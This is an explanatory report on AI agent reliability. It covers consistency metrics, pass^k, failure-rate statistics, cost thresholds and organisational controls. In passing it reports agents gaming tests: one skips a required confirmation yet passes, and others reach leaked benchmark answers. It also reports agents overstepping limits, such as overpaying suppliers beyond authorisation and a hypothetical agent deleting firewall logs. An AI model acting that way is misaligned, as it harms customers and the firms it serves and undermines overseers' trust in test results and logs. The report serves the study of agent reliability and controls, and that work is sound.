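# AI agent reliability: how deployers and skeptics read the evidence, and which controls organisations adopt

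## What an AI agent is, who judges its reliability, and what counts as a control

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, using tools, to complete a task. The model itself only produces text, and the tools are ordinary software that acts on that text to look up a record, send an email, run a program or move money. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and carry out office procedures. Agents make mistakes, sometimes on requests they handled correctly an hour earlier, and the people who build, buy, study and run them disagree about how much that matters. The disagreement is about reliability, which is how far an agent behaves the same way each time, withstands changed conditions, signals its likely failures and limits the harm they cause.

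The word "agent" long caused confusion. The programmer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions from Twitter users and sorted them into 13 groups. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), still finds no consensus, but it lists common features that fit Willison's wording, such as some independent planning and actions over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. Business executives often use "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff. Willison rejects that usage because an agent, unlike an employee, cannot take responsibility for a mistake.

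A chatbot that only answers questions falls outside the definition. It can mislead a customer about a refund, but it cannot pay one.

### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that handle returns in a simulated online shop. The shop has a database of orders, tools that read or change the database, a written policy, and customers played by a second language model. One customer wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. She asks how much each option would save her and wants the one that saves more. The agent succeeds if it tells her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and then returns only the bottle.

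The agent works in a loop. A program around the model, often called a harness, sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a description of each tool. The model produces either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, such as "look up this order". The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then produces its next step. After several turns, the agent has the order details, the two sums and the customer's choice. It asks her to confirm, then calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the payment method. The loop ends when the task is complete or another stopping condition is met. One attempt, from instruction to finish, is called a run.

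The outcome depends on permissions and the environment as well as on the model and its tools. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and on which records. An agent that can change orders as well as read them may issue a wrong refund, not just give a wrong answer. IMDA separates this range of permitted actions from autonomy, the freedom to choose when and how to act. If the shop grants the refund tool, it could still require the agent to follow a fixed procedure or have a clerk approve every step. It could also let the agent work alone and inspect the results the next morning. The environment is everything the agent encounters while it works, including the database, the payment service, customers, and occasionally fraudsters.

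The simulated shop's software enforces some of its rules, while others exist only as written instructions. If an agent tries to send a refund to a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the software returns an error. The rules also require the customer to confirm a return first, but the software does not check this. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could skip the confirmation, leave the database correct, and still pass their test.

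Failures can also arise from how parts interact, even when each part seems to work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong. A shop has the same problem if it leaves last year's refund policy in its agent's document folder. Testing the model alone would not reveal the outdated document in either case.

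### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of runs that complete the task correctly. Reliability is about how successes and failures are distributed and what consequences the failures have. A programmer with good automatic tests can let a model try a problem ten times and keep an attempt that works. A shop whose agent serves customers cannot do this, because each customer gets one run.

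In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew four aspects of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and divided them into twelve metrics. The first aspect is consistency, which they illustrate with an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and refuses it twice. If approval is correct, the agent's success rate on that request is 60%. Another agent could have the same average by always succeeding on 60% of requests and always failing on the rest. The second agent is much easier for the airline to manage, because the airline can find out which requests it fails on and send those to staff.

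Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds up when conditions change. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same result, and rearranging the fields in an order record should not change the result. If a payment service times out once, the agent should not invent a confirmation number.

Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance which runs will fail. It depends largely on the confidence that an agent reports. If the refund agent reports high confidence in its correct decisions and low confidence in its wrong ones, the shop can pass the low-confidence cases to a clerk. If it reports 70% for every decision, the shop can't use that figure to choose which cases to pass on, even if 70% of the decisions are correct.

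The fourth aspect is bounded harm. Rabanser and colleagues call it safety, in a narrow sense that covers the severity of failures but not wider questions about an AI system's values. They compare two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. They also count broken rules that did no damage. Their airline agent must verify each caller's identity and refer refunds above $500 to a supervisor. If it skips the identity check because a caller has volunteered a booking reference, and the caller is genuine, nobody loses anything, but a thief could use the same shortcut.

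One objection is that the distinction between accuracy and reliability will disappear as agents improve, since an agent that never errs is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that agents on realistic tasks are not close to it. *New Paper*, a plain-language essay on the same work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, suggests that reliability would stop being a separate concern somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, at least for agents that work unattended where the stakes are high. That range is their judgement, not a measurement. They also concede that consistency is sometimes unwelcome. Variety is useful in a brainstorming tool, for example, but has no comparable use at a refund desk.

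Pan and colleagues, who come from reliability engineering, add that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. A new model, a rewritten instruction or an altered tool can make the old evidence worthless. The claim "Our refund agent is 95% reliable" does not meet these requirements. The figure might be based only on whether database entries were correct, leaving out skipped confirmations.

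### Four roles and the decisions that go with them

Developers, the companies or teams that build the model or the agent, decide whether to release an agent or extend what it can do. For the shop, they might add the refund tool to an agent that has so far only looked up orders. They need to know whether the new version is good enough and what to compare it with.

Critics decide whether a public claim is justified. When a company says that its agent handles returns as well as its staff do, a critic wants to know which returns the agent was tested on, how many times it tried each one, and what counted as a mistake.

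Governance staff work in the risk, compliance, legal and audit departments of a deployer, an organisation that puts an agent to work under its own responsibility. They decide whether the organisation can answer for the agent. If a customer disputes a refused refund, somebody has to show who allowed the agent to refuse refunds, under which rules, and what it did in this case. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Law and contracts may impose further duties.

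Operations engineers need to judge whether the service will keep working tonight. If the payment service slows down at ten in the evening, for example, an agent that retries after every delay may pay the same refund three times. These engineers often work to a service-level objective, a target for the share of requests that must succeed over a given period.

These are roles, and one person may hold two of them. In a small firm, the engineer who built the agent may also be on call for it at night. IMDA assigns design, testing and monitoring after launch to product teams, which covers the developer's role and part of the operations engineer's. Critics can also work in the industry. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, created the τ-bench test and used it to show how unevenly the leading models of 2024 performed.

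### Controls, by when they act

A control is any measure that prevents, detects, stops or repairs an agent's harmful or mistaken action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends dozens of controls. Pan and colleagues group controls by the kind of failure they address, while IMDA groups its technical controls by the stages of an agent's life, from design to operation. *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that the May 2026 revision adds case studies and keeps the framework's four parts.

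The table orders controls by when they take effect relative to the agent's action, so readers can more easily see which controls remain if an earlier one fails.

| When it acts | Control | What it does | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Permissions | Limit the tools and records that the agent can use | It can refund only orders that belong to the customer in the conversation |
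| | Isolation | Keeps the agent apart from other systems | It has no route to payroll or supplier payments |
| | Testing | Tries the agent on sample tasks before real use | Staff replay old return requests, several times each |
| | Human approval | Requires a person to accept an action before the agent performs it | A supervisor accepts or rejects any refund above $500 |
| During an action | Monitoring | Records and inspects what the agent does while it works | An alert goes out when hourly refunds double |
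| | Automatic blocking | Stops actions that break a fixed rule | The payment system rejects a second refund for the same item |
| | Shut-off | Stops the agent quickly and withdraws its access | An engineer cancels its payment credentials and sends customers to staff |
| After an action | Logs | Keep a record of each step | An auditor finds which policy text the agent had retrieved |
| | Rollback | Restores a system to its state before the action | Staff restore order records that the agent changed wrongly |
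| | Incident response | Assigns people to contain a failure and repair its cause | A team traces the overpaid customers and corrects the fault |
| Across the organisation | Inventory of agents | Lists every agent in use and its access | The list reveals a second refund agent in another department |
| | Named owner | Makes one person answerable for the agent | The head of customer service sets its refund limit |
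| | Insurance | Pays part of the cost of a loss | An insurer covers some of the cost of a run of mistaken refunds |

The boundaries between types of control are less clear than a table suggests. Permissions belong before the action, but a single check at start-up is not enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker who takes over one component can exploit an old authorisation, so they recommend a fresh check for each request. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and keeping requests short enough for a person to understand.

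Rollback offers limited protection against wrong refunds. The shop can restore an order record in seconds, but IMDA counts payments among irreversible actions, and the shop may have to ask the customer to return the money. It therefore has to rely more on permissions, blocking and approval. Engineers also use "rollback" to mean returning to an earlier version of the agent, which can prevent further wrong refunds but doesn't recover money already paid out.

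Logs can be deleted, and even a complete log can mislead its reader. In one hypothetical scenario from the six agencies, a user tells a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs. In another scenario, an attacker works through a trusted purchasing agent, and the records look legitimate because they carry the agent's identity.

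Merely listing agents in a spreadsheet does little. An inventory becomes fully a control when the organisation regularly compares it with the agents actually running and refuses access to any that are not listed, as the agencies recommend. Unlike the other controls, insurance does not change what the agent does, and the agencies' guidance does not cover it. It repairs only the financial part of a loss, and a shop's insurance does not help a customer who was wrongly refused a refund.

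## Why one success rate can justify opposite decisions

An agent's developer and a bank can agree that the agent succeeds in 95% of test runs and still make opposite decisions about using it, without either misreading the figure. The success rate doesn't show how long the real tasks are, whether the same tasks keep failing, how much harm a failure does, or how many runs were tested. Each of these factors can be examined with a short calculation, although some of the assumptions involved fit agents badly.

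### Small errors over long tasks

Suppose a run succeeds only if all n of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. The run then succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a five-step refund about 95% of the time, but a 50-step loan file only about 61% of the time. This is one reason a short demonstration can mislead a bank that watches the refund and then gives the agent the loan file. At 99.9% per step, the agent would complete the loan file about 95% of the time.

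Steps are hard to count, because reading an order and checking its date could be one step or two. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) instead measures tasks by how long they take a person. Ord assumes that an agent has the same risk of failing, called the hazard, in every minute of that time. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For a task of length t, the success rate is 0.5^(t/h), so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

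The formula also gives the longest task an agent can complete at a required success rate. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, that is 19 minutes at 80%, 9 minutes at 90% and 52 seconds at 99%. A programmer who checks everything the agent produces may be willing to give it hour-long tasks, but a deployer that needs 99% would have to limit the same agent to tasks under a minute.

Ord drew on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task agents can complete (the 50% length is its "time horizon"). The constant hazard fitted roughly, but it overestimated agents' success on short tasks. It puts the 80% length at about a third of the 50% length, whereas METR's Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Ord gave up the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*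 (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull. Its shape parameter equals 1 when the hazard is constant and is lower when the hazard declines during a task. Estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and at that value an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks of about three seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% length twenty times longer. Ord calls such lengths "deeply uncertain", so a bank that needs 99% reliability cannot tell from a test centred on 50% how long a task it can give an agent.

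Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves cannot establish whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a declining hazard. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. It succeeds on 72% of ten-minute tasks. A constant hazard across all tasks would imply 51% success on twenty-minute tasks, but the agent succeeds on 56%. The hazard therefore appears to fall, although it is constant within each task.

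In Zhao's own experiments, steps became harder when they belonged to a longer task. A small open model worked through chains of simple sums in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. On this model, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao supplied the correct 24th result and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate dropped back to the short-task level. Although the experiments used sums rather than jobs with tools and customers, they give deployers a reason to split long jobs into short ones and check each result before starting the next.

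The assumption that steps fail independently is also wrong when the agent notices and repairs its errors, this time in the agent's favour. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and fixes four of every five errors, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of an older and a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. But some mistakes, perhaps including a payment to the wrong person, can't be repaired.

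Adding a second agent to check the first helps less when the two share weaknesses. Suppose a shop does this, and each agent misses 10% of errors. If the misses were independent, only 1% of errors would get past both. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities in this way without evidence of independence, because agents built on the same model often fail together. If the checker tends to miss the same errors as the first agent, the true figure could be close to 10%.

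### Fixed and random failures

Two refund agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One is steady: it handles the same four-fifths of request types correctly every time and fails the rest every time. The other is erratic, with an 80% chance of success on any request. The measure pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, distinguishes them. It is the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed, averaged across tasks. The steady agent's pass^5 is 1 on four-fifths of the tasks and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.80. The erratic agent's pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, on every task.

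Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that the tester must compute pass^k for each task before averaging across tasks. Raising the overall 80% to the fifth power instead gives 0.33 for both agents, which hides the difference between them.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 6 of the 56 possible groups of five qualify, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.11. Raising 6/8 to the fifth power gives 0.24, but Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

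Yao and colleagues contrast pass^k with pass@k, an older measure from programming that gives the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k reverses the ranking of the two agents.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| All of five runs succeed (pass^5) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Success rate after the shop removes the tasks that always fail | 100% | 80% |

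The steady agent always fails on the same requests, so the shop can send those to staff, like the airline in the earlier example. The erratic agent would still fail on a fifth of the remaining requests, whichever ones staff took. But a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works should prefer the erratic agent, because the steady agent will fail every time at a task it cannot do.

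Real agents show both patterns. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), models attempted 25 simulated banking tasks eight times each, without further instructions from a user. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar pass rates, 38.5% and 42.0% of runs, but Opus passed six of the tasks all eight times, while Gemini passed no task every time. Gemini also failed some tasks the same way in every run. Asked to distribute $40,000 among partners, it paid out the right total in the same wrong shares all eight times, apparently because it left a $275 receivable out of the allocation.

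METR's data suggest that agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either every run succeeded or every run failed. The expected figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and a task's difficulty depended only on its length. The pattern can also depend on the kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one group of tasks, meaning it solved each task either all three times or never. Other agents were consistent on one group and inconsistent on another.

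Many published scores can't distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) criticises papers for often reporting only the average success rate, and too often from a single run per task. A single run can't show whether an agent would get the same result if it tried the task again.

A fence also has to depend on something staff or software can recognise before the run starts, and it may not stay in the right place. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found that agents which coped with reworded instructions still broke down when the researchers changed the structure of the task, for example by renaming functions in a program or reordering the columns of a database. A shop that has tested its agent on many phrasings of a refund request therefore knows little about how the agent will perform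 after the shop reorganises its order records.

### What a failure costs

Let B be what a deployer gains from a success and L what it loses from a failure, both compared with not using the agent. With a success rate of p, the average net gain per task is pB − (1 − p)L. Delegating is worthwhile when this is positive, which means p must exceed L/(B + L).

Suppose a developer uses its agent to fix small faults in its own code. A success saves $20 of a programmer's time, and a failure costs $100, mostly in time spent finding and undoing it. The agent is worth using if it succeeds more than 83% of the time (100/120). A bank considers the same agent for supplier payments. It would also gain $20 from each success, but a failure would cost it $5,000, so its threshold is 99.6% (5,000/5,020). If the agent succeeds 95% of the time on both kinds of work, the developer gains an average of $14 per task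 and the bank loses $231.

The relevant success rate is the one for the tasks actually delegated. If a success earns $20 and a failure loses $100, both of the 80% agents fall short of the threshold and lose an average of $4 per task. Once the shop stops giving the steady agent the tasks it fails, that agent earns $20 on each task it still does. The erratic agent keeps losing money unless some other control catches its mistakes.

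People who agree about p may still disagree about L, which is harder to measure. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost $50 and the hundredth costs $50,000. The average loss is then about $550, and if each success gains $20, the agent must succeed about 96% of the time to break even. A developer that has seen only the $50 failures would calculate 71%. Critics have good reason to ask about the hundredth failure, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the expected loss.

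Some losses are also partly recoverable. In five of eight runs of one of Rupawalla's equipment-financing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 paid suppliers $21,320 more than the bank had authorised. If a real bank gained $20 from each success and never recovered the excess, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% to break even. If it spent $500 to recover all the money, it would need about 96%. Controls that catch or reverse failures also lower the required success rate, but they add their own costs.

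The comparison so far assumes that clerks make no mistakes, but they do. Suppose the agent saves the bank $20 of a clerk's time on every payment, whether or not the payment is correct. The bank saves money as long as the agent's failure rate is less than 0.4 percentage points (20/5,000) above the clerk's. If the clerk gets 1% of payments wrong, an agent that is right 98.6% of the time breaks even. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands near-perfection from an agent without asking how often staff make mistakes. The calculation assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, which is doubtful if an agent can repeat one error across thousands of payments before anybody notices. It also considers only average losses, so a small firm that a single large loss could ruin has good reason to demand a more reliable agent.

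### How many clean runs a claim needs

A bank that needs 99.6% still has to test whether the agent reaches it. If the true failure rate is f, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to show the same thing.

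Higher stakes raise both the success rate an agent must reach and the number of test runs needed to show that it does. The developer that needs 83% can stop after 17 runs without a failure, while the bank needs about 750.

A short record with no failures is weak evidence of reliability. Eight successes in eight runs give a perfect pass^8 score but are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of the margin of error is zero when every run succeeds, even though the true success probability may be well below one.

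Repeating the same few tasks does not solve the problem either. Suppose a tester records 3,000 clean runs, made up of 20 randomly chosen tasks with 150 runs each. An agent that always fails on 1% of task types, ten times the rate the tester hopes to rule out, has an 82% chance of producing this result, because the 20 tasks will probably include none of the types it fails on. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the same mistake with 20 simulated tasks of 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3. More runs make the results for those 20 tasks more precise but provide no information about other tasks.

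A model update weakens the evidence a deployer has collected, and Pan and colleagues want deployers to retest the parts it affects. A shop that checks 100 refunds a day needs a month to check 3,000, so if its supplier replaces the model every three weeks, it never reaches 3,000 on any one model. Replaying stored requests would be much faster, but the result would cover only the kinds of request in the store. The old record still gives some reason to expect good results from a similar model, but the shop can apply the 3/n rule to the new model using old results only if the failure rate stayed the same, which is what it needs to find out.

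A higher average success rate also leaves room for opposite decisions. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 simulated banking-support tasks, and its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The new version did better on 69 tasks and worse on 28. Chance probably explains some of these 97 changes, since only 46 were large enough to distinguish from noise. The 14.5-point gain gives a developer a good reason to release the new version. But a bank that had kept the old version away from the tasks it failed would have to test again to learn which tasks to keep from the new one.

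## What repeated tests of agents find

The most detailed study of whether agents repeat their successes comes from Princeton University. Rabanser and colleagues, who defined the four aspects of reliability described earlier, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that agents had become far more accurate over that period but only slightly more reliable. The strength of that conclusion depends on how they measured reliability.

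### Five runs of every task

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline version of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or write code, and each has one short correct answer. In the airline version of τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. Another team had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26.

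Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. The remaining variation came from sources such as numerical rounding and server load. Many deployers leave some randomness on because it can improve accuracy, so the test may overstate how consistent agents are in ordinary use.

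The researchers then changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five ways in the style of hurried users, with typos and missing words. The test software made tools time out or return errors, and it renamed data fields and altered date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

### How the scores work

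Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The consistency dimension averages this score with two others, which measure how similar the agent's actions are from run to run and how much its costs and running time vary.

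Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches actual success. The tester sorts the N results into groups by confidence. For each group b, with n results, the tester takes the gap between the success rate y and the average confidence c, weights it by the group's size, and subtracts the total from 1:

Calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |y − c|

An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 60% of them scores 0.70 for calibration. Calibration does not enter the overall score directly. The predictability dimension instead uses the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. The Brier score also reflects discrimination, which is whether the agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right.

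Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. The researchers average it over rephrased instructions, tool faults and altered formats. The overall score gives the three dimensions equal weight:

R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the violations' average severity. They leave it out of R, the overall reliability score, because an average would hide rare disasters. If an agent causes the worst kind of harm on 1% of tasks and none on the rest, its safety score is 0.99. That is higher than any agent's R, so including it would make the agent look more reliable. The researchers want deployers to treat safety as a separate hard limit.

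### Small gains in reliability

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy climbed on both. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but perform them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better. On GAIA, however, they had not become noticeably better at telling which individual answers were wrong, and some of the latest had become worse. A deployer that wanted to send doubtful cases to staff would have gained little from the better overall estimates. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem.

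Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website, lists the scores of all 15 agents. The figures on Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 show how much a reader can miss by looking only at the overall score.

| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |
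| Safety, scored separately | 1.00 | 0.96 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5's scores on the three dimensions average 0.79, but its consistency score is only 0.61. An agent that scored 0.79 on each dimension would have the same overall result, although its runs would vary much less. A bank that must treat identical applications identically therefore needs the consistency score as well as the average.

In late November 2026, the tracker still included no model released after May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of models, including GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, and the study provides no direct evidence about them.

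### Can growing capability lower the score?

Critics can infer from the study that more capable models will not become dependable unless developers work on reliability separately, and Rabanser and colleagues argue much the same. But there is reason for caution, because the score for outcome consistency can fall as an agent gets better at a task. The score is 1 for an agent that always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. If successive versions of an agent succeed at a task in 10%, 50% and 90% of runs, they score 0.64, 0 and 0.64.

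The published scores show that a less accurate agent can be more consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds in 16.7% of runs across the two benchmarks and scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, while GPT-5.5 succeeds in 71.1% and scores 0.71. On τ-bench alone, Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it kept failing the same tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* records a success rate of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76.

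Rabanser and colleagues chose the formula to separate consistency from success. They noticed that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, and suggest that low accuracy was the likely reason. But like the steady refund agent, an agent that always fails the same tasks is useful only if it succeeds at others.

The formula for outcome consistency cannot account for the whole gap between accuracy and reliability. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency dimension and a ninth of the overall reliability score, R, so even a fall from 1 to 0 would lower R by only 0.11. Once an agent succeeds at a task more than half the time, further improvement also raises its outcome consistency. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the success rate on τ-bench rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, and outcome consistency rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.83.

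Predictability has the opposite bias. If an agent reports 100% confidence on every task, its Brier score equals its success rate, so its predictability rises whenever it becomes more accurate, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish successes from failures. This matters because the study found severe overconfidence on τ-bench. Princeton's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* put overall reliability at 0.81 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for the newer GPT-5.5. Predictability accounted for nearly two-thirds of that gain. Some of the improvement in predictability only reflected higher accuracy, but some was real, since GPT-5.5 had a 72% chance of giving a higher confidence to a success than to a failure, compared with 57% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for guessing.

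The comparison of trends is also weak because reliability had much less room to rise than success rates did. Success rates on the tracker run from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability runs from 0.69 to 0.87, so even the least reliable agent has more than two-thirds of the maximum score. In their essay on the study, Rabanser and colleagues concede that slower progress in reliability than in accuracy need not mean slow progress. If the reliability trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

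The low scores are stronger evidence than the trend. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on GAIA, and a deployer can judge whether that is good enough without comparing it with earlier models.

### Ceilings, leaked answers and model judges

Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and had almost no room to improve. Eight of the 15 agents on the tracker, including the least accurate one, score 1.00 after rounding for coping with tool faults. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling and say that they tested only some of the disturbances an agent would meet at work, where a supplier might replace a whole database layout.

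The fault test also seems to have been mild. The software picked 20% of tool calls for a fault, but in the published pseudocode it then retries each of those calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of all calls would return an error to the agent. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a payment service that is down for an hour. Rephrasing the instructions revealed larger differences between models, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

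The researchers corrected two other problems before the final version. Their original formula for outcome consistency gave a task 0 unless all its runs agreed, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. The researchers also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers, either in a file stored beside the question or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. They blocked these routes and added newer models, and Princeton reports that the general trend remained. Similar leaks could distort other accuracy figures, since an agent that looks up the answers can appear both accurate and consistent.

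The preprint uses GPT-4o to judge safety, and an open review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, objects that nobody had established how well the model assesses harm. Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to check the judgements against people's. Their severity weights are also debatable. The judge's instructions class the exposure of personal data as a high-severity error, with a score of 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula gives scores in that range only a medium weight of 0.5. These choices affect the claim that newer models break fewer rules, but not the overall reliability score, which excludes safety.

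The reviewer also doubts the agents' own confidence ratings, which can shift with the wording of the question. The researchers reply that most customers of commercial models have no access to the models' internal signals, so asking the agent is the practical option. The reviewer also wants guidance on weighting the overall score, because a financial firm would care more about harmful errors than about variable running costs, and asks whether some of the twelve metrics are correlated, in which case the average would count the same property twice.

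### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

A newer test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026), covers the models that the Princeton tracker lacks. It has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses.

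Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a family of similar questions correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. This extends pass^k from a single task to a family of tasks. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their estimated probability of getting all sixteen answers right averaged only 86%.

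| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | Sixteen tries across a family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Scores inevitably fall somewhat when one mistake in sixteen answers counts as failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread at random, it would pass about 70% of families. It passes 92% because its answers to a given question are nearly always all correct or all incorrect. GPT-6 Luna is much less consistent. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

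Results from the question families suggest that fixed failures will be hard to predict. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in its family. In most families where a leading model made any mistake, it answered the other three questions correctly every time. A shop that tests its agent on one version of a request could therefore miss a failure on a close variant.

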